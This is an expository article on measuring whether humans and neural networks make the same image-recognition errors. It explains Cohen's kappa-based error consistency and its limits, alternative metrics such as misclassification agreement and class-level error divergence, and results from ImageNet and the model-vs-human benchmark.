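Comparing observers answer by answer is an idea from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. In 1964 David Green, who worked on hearing, distinguished "molar" from "molecular" psychophysics. A molar theory of how people hear a faint tone in noise might predict that a listener will detect it on 75% of trials, while a molecular theory would predict which trials those are. As Geirhos and colleagues recount, Green thought the field should aim to predict responses to individual stimuli, and he expected accuracy to stop being a good way to compare theories once they improved. Several theories might all predict 75% but disagree almost completely about which trials the listener will miss.

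ImageNet accuracy is a molar measure, meaning that it summarises responses over many images without recording which ones the observer got wrong. A confusion matrix, a table of how often an observer mistakes each category for each other one, is also molar, although it looks more detailed. If two observers each call 5 of 50 cats "dog", that entry is the same in both matrices even if they were wrong about different cats.

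Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, faced the same problem when they compared children with adults. The two groups could have similar accuracy even if each struggled with images the other found easy, and average accuracy would then not show a change of strategy during childhood. The researchers therefore also compared the answers image by image, and found that children as young as four tended to fail on the same noisy images as adults.

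### The same answers by different procedures

Shared errors do not establish a shared strategy, because different procedures can give identical answers. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two standard methods for sorting a list. Quicksort picks one item, moves the smaller items in front of it and the larger ones behind it, and then does the same within each part. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two items at the front. Both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, and they give the same result as each other for any other list of numbers.

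Geirhos and colleagues call a mapping from inputs to outputs a decision rule. Quicksort and Mergesort implement the same decision rule with different strategies. A program that shuffles the list implements a different rule, which a few outputs would usually reveal. On this account, shared errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

Telling the two sorting methods apart takes evidence other than their output, such as how long they run. A simple version of Quicksort that always picks the first item as the pivot becomes very slow on a long list that is already in order, while Mergesort does not. Vision researchers can similarly look at response times or brain activity as well as answers.

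Observers can also share errors for reasons that have little to do with strategy. Some photographs are so dark or blurred that almost any observer would miss the object. Wrong labels also produce shared errors and, judging by Guo's audit, account for many of those that networks share on ImageNet. Any test also covers a limited set of images, so two systems that share all ten errors on 100 photographs may still make different errors on the next 100.

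### Must a shared strategy produce shared errors?

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Beyond accuracy* (2020), one reviewer objected that Geirhos and colleagues took the link between errors and strategies for granted and offered little evidence for it. The reviewer suggested that people and networks might use very similar high-level strategies and still fail on different images because, for example, they differ in how they first represent colour.

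Two systems can follow the same rule and still produce different results. Suppose two people pick strawberries by looking for red among the leaves, and one of them is red–green colour-blind. They will miss different berries. Likewise, two computers that run Quicksort on differently corrupted copies of a list will return different results.

Whether the objection defeats the argument depends on what "strategy" covers. Geirhos and colleagues use the word for the whole algorithm. If that includes the colour coding, then a difference in colour coding is a difference in strategy, and the argument holds. But its conclusion is then modest. Different errors show that people and networks differ somewhere between the image and the answer, and that difference may come very early. They do not show a difference in later steps, such as how parts are combined into an object, which is what many readers would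 take "a different way of recognising" to mean.

Experiments can test a suspected cause by removing it. Huber and colleagues' noisy images were all greyscale, yet their networks' errors still matched people's much less closely than people's errors matched each other's. Colour in the images therefore cannot explain that gap, though other early differences, such as sensitivity to fine detail, still could.

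A second reviewer suspected that people and networks were doing different tasks. A network trained on ImageNet's labels learns to predict which search query returned an image. The people in the experiments probably approached the task differently, and observers who answer different questions may make different errors even if they see alike. Geirhos and colleagues had reduced the mismatch by using 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog and chair. People chose among these, and the researchers averaged each network's probabilities for all the ImageNet classes in each category, such as the breeds of dog. People therefore didn't need to know the breeds, but the networks had still learned from ImageNet's labels.

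People also answer inconsistently when they see the same stimuli twice. In a typical experiment, where people say which of two noisy stimuli contains a faint signal, they give the same answer to an exact repeat about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People are no doubt more consistent when they name clear photographs, but they make most of their errors on images they are unsure about.

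Two people who share a strategy can still make different errors, because a person does not always give the same answer to the same image. Suppose that 20 of the 100 images are hard, and that a person has an even chance of missing each hard image but never misses an easy one. The person misses 10 on average. On a second run the person again misses about 10, but only about 5 are the same as before. Two people with the same strategy and the same hard images would also share about 5 errors. They would share about 1 if their errors were independent, and about 10 if the same strategy always gave the same answer.

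Differences between people lower the expected agreement further. An abstract in *ASA 129th Meeting* (1995), an acoustics conference programme, reports how listeners responded to 30 noise samples in a detection task. Two parts of the same listener's results typically correlated at 0.85, while results from different listeners correlated below 0.7. Vision also varies between people. Among the ten people whose answers Geirhos and colleagues analysed, accuracy on line drawings ranged from 61% to 96%. The most accurate person missed about 4 drawings in 100 and the least accurate about 39, so they could have shared at most about 4 errors per 100 drawings.

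A fair test compares a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, which is called the human ceiling. The comparison works best if people use roughly the same strategy. If their strategies differ, both those differences and random variation lower the ceiling, and researchers would have to test each person twice to separate the two effects. A model could then fall short of the ceiling even if it closely matched one particular person.

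### Why researchers use degraded images

Researchers learn most about observers' strategies by comparing their errors, but good observers make few errors and perfect ones make none. Geirhos and colleagues report that people and networks both reach about 96% accuracy when sorting ordinary ImageNet photographs into 16 categories. If two such observers made independent errors, they would both fail on only about one image in 625.

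Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, advise experimenters to aim for around 75% accuracy, and never more than 90%, and to collect at least 1,000 answers from each observer. At 75%, each observer makes 250 errors in 1,000 images, and two observers should share 62 or 63 errors if their errors are independent. An excess of shared errors is much easier to detect when that many are expected than when only one is.

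Researchers usually lower accuracy by making the images harder. Geirhos and colleagues used answers to line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds. Huber and colleagues made up to 35% of an image's pixels black or white, and describe distortion as a "magnifying glass" for strategies. As the noise increased, people's errors overlapped more.

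On Huber and colleagues' undistorted images, by contrast, networks agreed with people only at chance level. This is weak evidence of different strategies in ordinary seeing, because there were only 80 such images and adults got nearly all of them right. The five networks also agreed with one another only at chance level on these images, so the test probably contained too few errors to reveal a shared strategy even if there was one.

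It is less clear what degraded images reveal about ordinary seeing. Geirhos and colleagues defend their use by pointing out that neuroscientists learned what cells in the visual system respond to by showing animals simple bars rather than natural scenes. Artificial images can also separate cues that usually occur together. In an ordinary photograph, a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so an observer who relies on the outline and one who relies on the fur will both answer "cat". Their answers differ only when the cues conflict, as in an image that combines a cat's outline with elephant skin.

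One NeurIPS reviewer thought the comparison was unfair. People see edges and silhouettes throughout their lives, while the networks had been trained only on photographs, so their answers to these images might mean very little. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the authors added results on ordinary photographs, but maintained this objection. Another reviewer noted that the images had been designed to be easy for people and hard for networks. On the line drawings, people averaged 87% and ResNet-50, a standard CNN, managed 14%. At those accuracies, the two can both be right or both be wrong on at most 27 images in 100, whatever their strategies. The line drawings therefore do not compare equally accurate observers.

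Training networks on degraded images makes those images more familiar, but it does not give the networks a general ability to cope with degradation. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reviews experiments in which networks trained on one kind of distortion became better than people at recognising images with that distortion, but improved little or not at all on others. People, unlike these networks, do not seem to need separate training for each distortion. Still, two systems could recognise clear photographs in the same way and differ only on images unlike any that one of them had learned from.

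How much this matters depends on the kind of degradation. Wichmann and Geirhos count recognition under partial occlusion, changes of lighting and moderate noise among the basic human abilities that a model has to reproduce. People deal with such conditions routinely, for example at dusk or in fog, so errors on moderately degraded photographs are fairly relevant to ordinary vision. Images of cats with elephant skin are more useful for finding out which features an observer uses. Researchers could instead collect naturally hard photographs, but Guo's audits showed that selecting images that models get wrong can also select mislabelled ones.

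### Four meanings of "human-like"

A claim that a model recognises objects as people do may be about its score, its errors, the features it uses or its mechanism, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. Wichmann and Geirhos draw several of these distinctions when they argue that no single ranking can measure how good a model of human vision is.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What it leaves open |
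|---|---|---|
| Same score | Accuracy on the same test | Which images each observer misses |
| Same errors | Answers compared image by image | Which features led to those answers |
| Same features | Images in which cues conflict, or from which one cue is missing | How the observer combines the features |
| Same mechanism | Evidence about the steps between image and answer | Whether the same steps run on similar physical parts |

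The claim that two observers make errors on the same images is stricter than the claim that they have the same accuracy. It is stricter still if they must also give the same wrong answers. For example, both might misclassify a photograph of a cat, one as a dog and the other as a chair.

Two observers can make the same errors while relying on different features. A photograph that is too dark to show a cat's outline probably hides its fur as well, so an observer who relies on outline and one who relies on fur may both miss the cat. Two observers might also use the same features, outline and fur, but give them different weights, and so make different errors when one of the two is unclear.

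Researchers can investigate features more directly by limiting what a network can use. BagNet, a network that Wichmann and Geirhos discuss, was designed to use only small patches of an image, without any information about how they fit together into an overall shape. It still resembled several standard CNNs in its errors, its sensitivity to particular features and how parts of the image interacted. This suggests that the standard networks also relied heavily on local patches, although they could have used shape. Similar errors alone would have been weaker evidence, because the argument also depends on knowing that BagNet could not use overall shape.

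A claim about mechanism concerns the steps that cause the answer. A network and a brain could share a mechanism despite being made of different materials, just as two different computers can run Quicksort. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish statistical models, which only have to predict answers correctly, from mechanistic models, which also have to explain how the image produces the answer. In 2023 they regarded deep networks as statistical models of human vision at best, because methods for explaining the networks' decisions were still too immature.

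Some of the networks Huber and colleagues tested recognised distorted images about as accurately as people did, but had trained on far more images than a child could have seen. The researchers take this as a sign that people and networks reached a similar ability by different means, and compare it to flight, which evolved separately in insects, birds and bats.

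## Measuring whether two observers make the same errors

Error consistency is based on κ (kappa), a statistic the psychologist Jacob Cohen devised in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to a record of which images each observer got right or wrong.

### From agreement to κ

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they are both right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This gives

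chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ divides the agreement beyond chance by the excess that complete agreement would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two observers who are each right on 90 of 100 images, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

| Errors in common | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
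| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

If the two observers never get the same image wrong, the score is only −0.11, because observers this accurate can disagree on few images. To reach −1, each would have to be right on exactly the half of the images that the other got wrong.

The two people in the earlier example use the same strategy and find the same 20 images hard, yet they would have only about five errors in common, which gives a κ of about 0.44. A model's κ should therefore be compared with the κ between humans rather than with 1.

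Observers can agree on most images and still have a low κ. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, calculate that two independent observers with 95% accuracy agree on 90.5% of images. If two observers with that accuracy agree on 91%, κ is only 0.05. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical)* (2023) recounts an objection by Gwet, who thinks the chance correction wrongly treats every judgement as if the rater had made it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that any measure has trouble showing high reliability when the cases hardly differ. An easy image test has this problem because almost every outcome is "right".

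κ can also be written in terms of how hard the images are. Let m be 1 if the model is right on an image and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the share of people who are right on it. Athreya and Malladi show that

κ = 2 Cov(m, p) / (1 − chance agreement)

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if the model tends to be right on the images that more people get right. κ therefore measures whether the model and people find the same images hard, whatever the reason.

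Mixing easy and hard images in a test can raise κ even when two observers' errors are independent at each level of difficulty. Suppose half the photographs are clear and half are blurred, and each observer is right on 95% of the clear ones and 55% of the blurred ones. If their errors are independent within each half, κ is 0 for each half but 0.21 for all the images together, because both observers do worse on blurred images. In the comparisons that Klein and colleagues re-analysed, the researchers had avoided this problem by calculating κ separately for each kind and strength of distortion and then averaging the results.

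### κ for the 2014 annotators

The organisers of the ImageNet competition never calculated κ for their human annotators, but they published the counts it requires. Karpathy and GoogLeNet were both right on 1,352 of the 1,500 images they both classified. Only Karpathy was right on 72, only GoogLeNet on 46, and neither on 30. These counts match the published error rates of 5.1% for Karpathy, who missed 46 + 30 = 76 images, and 6.8% for GoogLeNet, which missed 72 + 30 = 102.

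Observed agreement is (1,352 + 30) / 1,500 = 0.921. Chance agreement is 0.949 × 0.932 + 0.051 × 0.068 = 0.888. κ is therefore 0.033 / 0.112, or about 0.30. If their errors had been independent, Karpathy and GoogLeNet would both have misclassified about 5 of the images instead of 30.

The organisers also gave counts for the second annotator, and for the 204 images that both people labelled.

| | Karpathy and GoogLeNet | Second annotator and GoogLeNet | Karpathy and second annotator |
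|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,500 | 258 | 204 |
| Both right | 1,352 | 219 | 174 |
| Only the first-named right | 72 | 8 | 19 |
| Only the other right | 46 | 24 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 | 5 |
| κ | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 95% interval | 0.20 to 0.39 | 0.07 to 0.42 | 0.03 to 0.43 |

The intervals come from a formula that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969. Geirhos and colleagues warn that Cohen's earlier formula, which it replaced, is wrong but still widely used.

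On these figures, the two people's errors matched each other no better than Karpathy's matched the network's. The human–human κ is the lowest of the three, though the intervals overlap so much that the order means little. The organisers also noticed that the two people's errors overlapped little. A κ of 0.30 is therefore not proof that Karpathy and GoogLeNet recognise objects differently, because the same reasoning would imply that the two people do too. The two people's errors more likely differed because Karpathy had practised more and knew ImageNet's categories better.

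Wrong labels account for part of this overlap. The organisers thought 2 of the 5 images that both people missed were mislabelled. Without those two, the human–human κ falls to 0.14, with an interval that includes zero. They judged about 5 of the 1,500 images in the larger sample to be mislabelled. If Karpathy and GoogLeNet both missed all five, excluding those images gives a κ of 0.26 between them. Later audits of ImageNet's validation images found a much higher rate of wrong labels, so even these corrected values may be too high.

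These counts are a weak test of human-like recognition because an answer counted as right if any of five guesses matched the label, each of the three observers was right on at least 88% of the images, and the two people had only 204 images in common. But the counts are a reason not to interpret a human–model κ without a human–human κ from the same test.

### Unequal accuracy limits κ

Two observers with different accuracies cannot agree on every image, because the less accurate one must fail on some that the other gets right. Geirhos and colleagues give the limit: observed agreement can be at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. If p₁ is the higher accuracy, putting this into the formula for κ gives

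highest possible κ = 2p₂(1 − p₁) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

Suppose a person is right on 75% of the images and a model on 95%. They can agree on at most 80%, and chance agreement is 0.725, so κ cannot exceed 0.075 / 0.275, or about 0.27. It reaches that value only if the person also missed every image that the model missed. The limit falls quickly as the model improves:

| Model's accuracy (person at 75%) | Highest possible κ |
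|---|---|
| 75% | 1 |
| 85% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.27 |
| 99% | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 |

The result in the last row holds regardless of the person's accuracy. Klein and colleagues prove that if one observer makes no errors and the other makes some, κ is always 0. If neither makes any errors, κ is 0/0, which is undefined.

The limit on κ depends on the two accuracies as well as the gap between them. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proves that κ cannot exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²) when the accuracies differ by d. For a gap of 20 points, this maximum is 0.62, which observers can reach at accuracies of 60% and 40%. At 95% and 75%, the same gap limits κ to less than half of that.

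Cohen knew about this limit and recommended dividing κ by its maximum before judging the strength of agreement. Researchers have largely forgotten this advice, according to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022). For the 2014 counts, the division reverses the order of the two pairs. The maximum κ is 0.84 for Karpathy and GoogLeNet but only 0.60 for the two annotators, because their accuracies differ more, and the divided values are 0.35 and 0.38 respectively. The gap is still far too small to matter with samples of this size. Safak (2020), in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*, goes further and rescales agreement between the lowest and highest values that the accuracies allow.

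Whether to correct for the limit that unequal accuracies place on κ depends on what the researcher wants to know. A model with 95% accuracy and a person with 75% accuracy fail on different sets of images, and a low κ describes that correctly. But a low κ is misleading as evidence that the model finds different images hard, since a model that missed only the images people find hardest would also have a low κ. This is less of a problem when comparing people with each other, because their accuracies on the same images are usually closer together.

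### κ as a probability of copying

For equally accurate observers, Klein and colleagues prove that κ equals a probability of copying. Imagine that the second observer copies the first one's outcome, right or wrong, on a random share c of the images. On the other images its outcome is independent, with the same accuracy. The two then always agree on the copied images and agree at the chance rate on the rest:

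observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × chance agreement

Subtracting chance agreement and dividing by (1 − chance agreement) leaves c, the fraction of outcomes copied, so κ = c. In the example where each observer makes ten errors, sharing five gives a κ of 0.44, the value expected if one observer copied 44% of the other's outcomes. This comparison is meant to show how large a κ is, not to suggest that networks copy people.

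If the accuracies differ, κ equals c multiplied by a factor f. With p as the accuracy of the observer who is copied and q as the other's,

f = 2p(1 − p) / (p + q − 2pq)

This factor depends on which observer copies the other. For the person with 75% accuracy and the model with 95%, the highest possible κ of 0.27 could result from the model copying 20% of the person's outcomes or from the person copying 79% of the model's. When two observers differ in accuracy, κ alone therefore does not determine the copying probability.

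Klein and colleagues point out that f is 1 for any model if people are right exactly half the time. They therefore advise researchers comparing several models with people to make the images hard enough that people get half of them right. Each model's κ is then the share of human outcomes it would have copied, whatever its accuracy. Otherwise, they argue, a model may seem less similar to people simply because it is more accurate.

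The advice makes κ easier to interpret, but a model still needs accuracy similar to the person's to reach a high κ. A model that is right on 95% of the images makes errors on only 5%, so it can copy at most 10% of the outcomes of a person who is right on 50%, because about half of the copied outcomes will be errors. Its κ is therefore at most 0.10, compared with at most 0.27 if the person is right on 75%. The 50% target also differs from the paper's general advice to aim for around 75%, which is partly meant to keep participants motivated.

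### How many images a reliable κ needs

κ depends heavily on the few images that one or both observers miss, so it varies a lot from sample to sample. Klein and colleagues measure this variation with a bootstrap, which uses the collected data to imitate repeating the experiment:

1. From the N images in the experiment, draw N at random, putting each image back before the next draw. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
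2. Keep the two observers' outcomes for each drawn image together, and calculate κ for the new sample.
3. Repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

To see how many images an experiment needs, they also simulated pairs of equally accurate observers with a true κ of 0.5. Even with 400 images, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, so an experiment could easily yield 0.4 or 0.6. For observers with 75% accuracy, the 1969 formula gives the same width at 400 images and about 0.12 at 1,000. At 95% accuracy and 400 images, the width is nearly 0.4 because the observers make so few errors.

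Small samples of easy images also tend to give values of κ that are too low. Some bootstrap samples contain no errors by one of the observers, and κ is then 0 even if the two observers' errors usually coincide.

The human ceiling, meaning how well people agree with each other, is also uncertain. Athreya and Malladi compared ten people's answers to 80 silhouettes, which are objects filled in with black so that only the shape remains. The average κ over the 45 pairs of people was 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. With only 80 images, much of that spread is probably noise, though people's accuracy also varied, from 59% to 84%. A model below the average may still agree with people more than some people agree with each other.

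Researchers can compare a model with each person and average the results, or compare it once with the share of people who were right on each image. The second method might make the test easier because an average is less noisy than one person, so Athreya and Malladi compared the two. The results never differed by more than 0.013 for any of their 45 models. When they compared each person with the share of the other nine who were right, the average κ was 0.487, almost identical to the average over pairs of people.

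### What counts as an error

κ compares errors, so a researcher first has to decide which answers are errors. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces a test set of distorted images, accordingly begins its calculation of κ by checking every response against the ground truth. If the stored label is doubtful, κ is too. Suppose a person and a model both answer "groom" for the wedding photograph labelled "picket fence". They gave the same sensible answer, and κ counts it as a shared error. If the model answers "picket fence" instead, κ counts a disagreement, but under a rule that accepts both labels it counts an agreement, even though the two answers differ.

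Cue-conflict images make it harder to choose which answer counts as correct. For a cat with elephant skin, "cat" and "elephant" each match one of the cues, and there is no photographed object to determine which is right. In their table of accuracies, Geirhos and colleagues count the shape as correct, which makes their ten human observers right on 62% to 86% of the images and the CNN ResNet-50 right on 18%. People averaged about 78%, and with accuracies this far apart, κ between ResNet-50 and a typical person cannot exceed about 0.12. The measured value was 0.068, against 0.331 between people. Much of that gap follows from the difference in accuracy, which reflects the network's preference for texture. The low κ is evidence that ResNet-50 differs from people, but this is largely the same difference already seen in their shape and texture answers.

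Different rules can give very different limits for the same answers. Suppose a person and a model classify the same 100 cue-conflict images. The person answers by shape on 80, by texture on 10 and with something else on 10. The model answers by shape on 20, by texture on 60 and with something else on 20.

| Answer counted as correct | Person's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
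| Shape | 80% | 20% | 0.12 |
| Texture | 10% | 60% | 0.14 |
| Either | 90% | 80% | 0.62 |

Accepting either answer allows a much higher κ, but it also hides the difference the images were made to reveal, because a person who says "cat" and a model that says "elephant" would both be scored as correct.

Another approach is to score a model directly against people's answers. Athreya and Malladi calculate behavioural agreement, the share of images on which the model gives the most common human answer. This measure needs no ground truth, and a model gains nothing by being right where the most common human answer is wrong. They show that accuracy minus behavioural agreement equals the share of images on which the model is right and the most common human answer is wrong, minus the share on which both are wrong in the same way.

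Behavioural agreement comes closer to measuring whether a model answers as a person would, but it has weaknesses too. When most people are right, the most common answer is the correct one, so an accurate model scores well on both agreement and accuracy. The score also doesn't reflect how divided people were. If four people say "cat", three "dog" and three "bear", only "cat" earns credit. Finally, the score is imprecise in small tests, with a margin of error of up to 11 percentage points for 80 silhouettes.

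### Comparing the wrong answers

κ also treats all wrong answers alike. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, imagine two systems with almost the same accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats and the other for books. If they fail on the same bears, their κ is 1, although most people would find the first mistake far easier to understand.

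Their misclassification agreement (MA) looks only at the images that both observers got wrong and asks whether they gave the same wrong answer. They compare it to a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding, which their marks alone would not reveal. The formula has the same form as κ:

MA = (s − e) / (1 − e)

Here s is the share of these joint errors on which the two answers match, and e is the share expected to match by chance. To find e, we multiply, for each category, the share of joint errors on which one observer chose it by the share on which the other did, then add up the products.

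Suppose two observers both misclassify the same ten images. Both answer "dog" for four and "chair" for two. For two of the remaining four, the first answers "dog" and the second "chair", and for the last two the answers are reversed. Their answers match on 6 of 10 images. But each observer answered "dog" six times and "chair" four times, so we would expect a match rate of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 by chance. MA is therefore (0.6 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17.

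MA and κ do not always rise and fall together in real data. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people with one another and found that, when contrast was strongly reduced, they often failed on the same images but rarely chose the same wrong answer. Mild random noise and mild blur gave similar κ values, but the noise gave a much higher MA. The researchers suggest that mild distortion can create "false leads", which make an object look like one particular wrong thing to many people.

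MA leaves out every image that only one observer got wrong, so accurate observers provide very little data for it. Two independent observers with 95% accuracy would both be wrong on only two or three images in 1,000, and the two ImageNet annotators were both wrong on five. When images are so degraded that people can only guess, MA mostly compares guesses. It also ignores how similar two answers are, so "wolf" and "dog" count as a disagreement just as "book" and "dog" do. Wrong labels can inflate MA, since two observers who correctly answer "groom" for an image labeled "picket fence" count as making the same mistake.

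A high MA need not mean that particular images misled both observers in the same way. Suppose half the joint errors are cats and half are cars. Each observer calls 80% of the cats "dog" and the rest "bear", and calls 80% of the cars "truck" and the rest "boat", choosing independently for each image. MA is then about 0.52, because both observers tend to confuse cats with dogs and cars with trucks.

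Class-level error divergence (CLED) measures such tendencies directly. It compares how each observer's wrong answers are spread over the categories, using all of each observer's errors rather than only the shared ones. For each true category i, such as cats, one counts how often each observer gave each wrong answer, adds 0.5 to every count so that none is zero, and converts the counts into proportions. If Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the two observers' proportions, then

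CLED = Σᵢ wᵢ JSD(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

where wᵢ is the share of all the errors, from both observers together, that fall in category i. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of proportions P and Q. With M as their average,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If a person's errors on cats are 80% "dog" and 20% "bear", and a model's are 20% "dog" and 80% "bear", the divergence for cats is about 0.28, before any adjustment to the counts. In their 2024 paper, Xu and colleagues weighted by the number of errors, so the total grew with that number. The 2026 version uses shares instead, which makes results from tests of different sizes easier to compare.

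CLED can compare observers even if they saw different images. Researchers can apply it to old experiments that published only a confusion matrix, or use it to compare errors on blurred images with errors on noisy ones. Xu and colleagues compared distortions in this way in 2026 and found that a distortion's difficulty explained people's patterns of error better than its type did.

CLED, like the confusion matrices it is built from, cannot show whether two observers fail on the same images. It is also a poor measure of how often each observer fails, since 5 errors and 50 errors can be divided among the classes in similar proportions.

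CLED can make observers look more alike than they are when they make few errors. Suppose two observers take a test with 16 categories and each misclassifies one cat, the first as "dog" and the second as "bear". Their wrong answers don't overlap, so the divergence for cats would be 1 without the added 0.5s. Adding them makes both sets of proportions nearly even across the 16 categories, which lowers the divergence to about 0.04.

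## How closely models' errors have matched human errors since 2020

In the main comparisons since 2020, people have nearly always shared more errors with one another than with any model. The gap has narrowed, and in 2026 a few general-purpose models closed it on one small set of images. Most of these studies reuse the same human answers, so they differ mainly in which models they test and how they treat the images.

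### Sixteen CNNs in 2020

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency (κ) in a test of sixteen CNNs trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner, to the much deeper ResNet-152. They compared the CNNs with ten people on 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes, and with two people on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

On the cue-conflict images, κ was 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people, compared with 0.331 between one person and another. AlexNet's κ with people was slightly higher than ResNet-50's, at 0.080, although AlexNet is much less accurate on ImageNet. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system, reached 0.066. Its errors were typical of a CNN, and its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711.

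The sixteen networks varied widely in ImageNet accuracy. Whether the more accurate ones made more human-like errors depended on the images.

| Images | People | κ with people as ImageNet accuracy rises | Variation in κ explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images | 10 | No clear change | 0.1% |
| Line drawings | 10 | No clear change | 0.3% |
| Silhouettes | 10 | Rises | 25% |
| Ordinary photographs | 2 | Falls | 21% |

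The fall on ordinary photographs is the weakest of these results because it is based on two people and very few errors. The statistics also make the trends look more certain than they are, because they treat each pairing of a network with a person as a separate observation. The silhouettes, for example, have 160 observations from only sixteen networks and ten people.

Unequal accuracy also limited what κ could show. On the line drawings, the networks averaged 23% and people 87%, so κ between a typical network and a typical person could not exceed about 0.08. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks ranged from 24% to 56%. Over that range, the highest possible κ rises from about 0.19 to 0.59, so some rise in κ would be expected just because the better networks came closer to human accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies.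 But as with the cue-conflict images, κ for the line drawings added little to what the difference in accuracy already showed.

The networks had similar accuracies, so this limit hardly affects comparisons between them. On all three sets of degraded images, they agreed with one another more than people did. The highest κ was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in the number of layers (121 and 18) and in how those layers are connected. Engineers often combine several networks in the hope that their errors will cancel out, but this works less well if the networks fail on the same images.

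### The model-vs-human benchmark

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of images in a larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They released the images, the human answers and their code as a benchmark called model-vs-human, which several later studies use.

The benchmark contains 85,120 answers from 90 people, including the earlier answers to cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. Another set contains sketches, and one contains photographs with the texture of a painting. The other twelve sets each apply one kind of distortion, such as noise, blur, low contrast, rotation or false colours, often at several strengths. Four people viewed the same images in each of these twelve sets, so their errors could be compared.

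As in the 2020 study, people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. A patch of noise followed each image to interrupt the brain's slower feedback processing, which has no equivalent in most of the networks. The answers therefore show what people recognise in a single glance, and people might do better with more time. The benchmark's scores leave out the undistorted or easiest version of each of the twelve distortions. They also leave out any version on which people were right less than 20% of the time, because guesses reveal little about how someone sees.

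The 52 models differed in design, training method and amount of training data. The table shows some of them. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the averages for people.

| Observer | Training images | Average accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 72% | 0.43 |
| CLIP (vision-language model) | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
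| BiT-M ResNet-101 (CNN) | 14 million | 67% | 0.252 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 (CNN) | 940 million | 70% | 0.237 |
| ViT-L (vision transformer) | 1.3 million | 71% | 0.222 |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 1.3 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L, more data | 14 million | 73% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student (CNN) | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |
| AlexNet (CNN) | 1.3 million | 43% | 0.165 |

Training on more images than ImageNet contains was most clearly associated with a higher κ. Transformers also did somewhat better than CNNs. CLIP came closest to people. Its average accuracy was almost the same as theirs, so overall accuracy cannot explain why its κ was 0.28 instead of 0.43.

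Training on more data did not always raise κ. ViT-L had a slightly lower κ after training on 14 million images than after training on ImageNet alone. Noisy Student was by far the most accurate model, but its errors were among the least human-like. It had learned partly from labels another network generated, whereas CLIP learned from text from the web. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether better labels explained CLIP's result by having CLIP relabel ImageNet and training a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This made little difference. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 also handled most distorted images poorly, so CLIP's training method was not enough on its own either.

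The averages combine two patterns. On five sets (sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people were generally more accurate than the models. On these sets, a model's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly, and the models with the most training data came closest to people. On the sketches, a few of these models shared more errors with people than with standard networks. On the other twelve sets, the best models had become more accurate than people, and the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like.

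The limit on κ would tend to produce this split. As a model improves, its highest possible κ rises if it is less accurate than people, because its accuracy gets closer to theirs, and falls if it is already more accurate. The strong relationship on the five sets is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that accurate models recognise things as people do.

### Why networks fail on the same images

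In the 2021 study, networks of very different designs again tended to share errors. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the labels in those images but not necessarily in others. For example, models infer a pickelhaube, a spiked helmet, from a military uniform.

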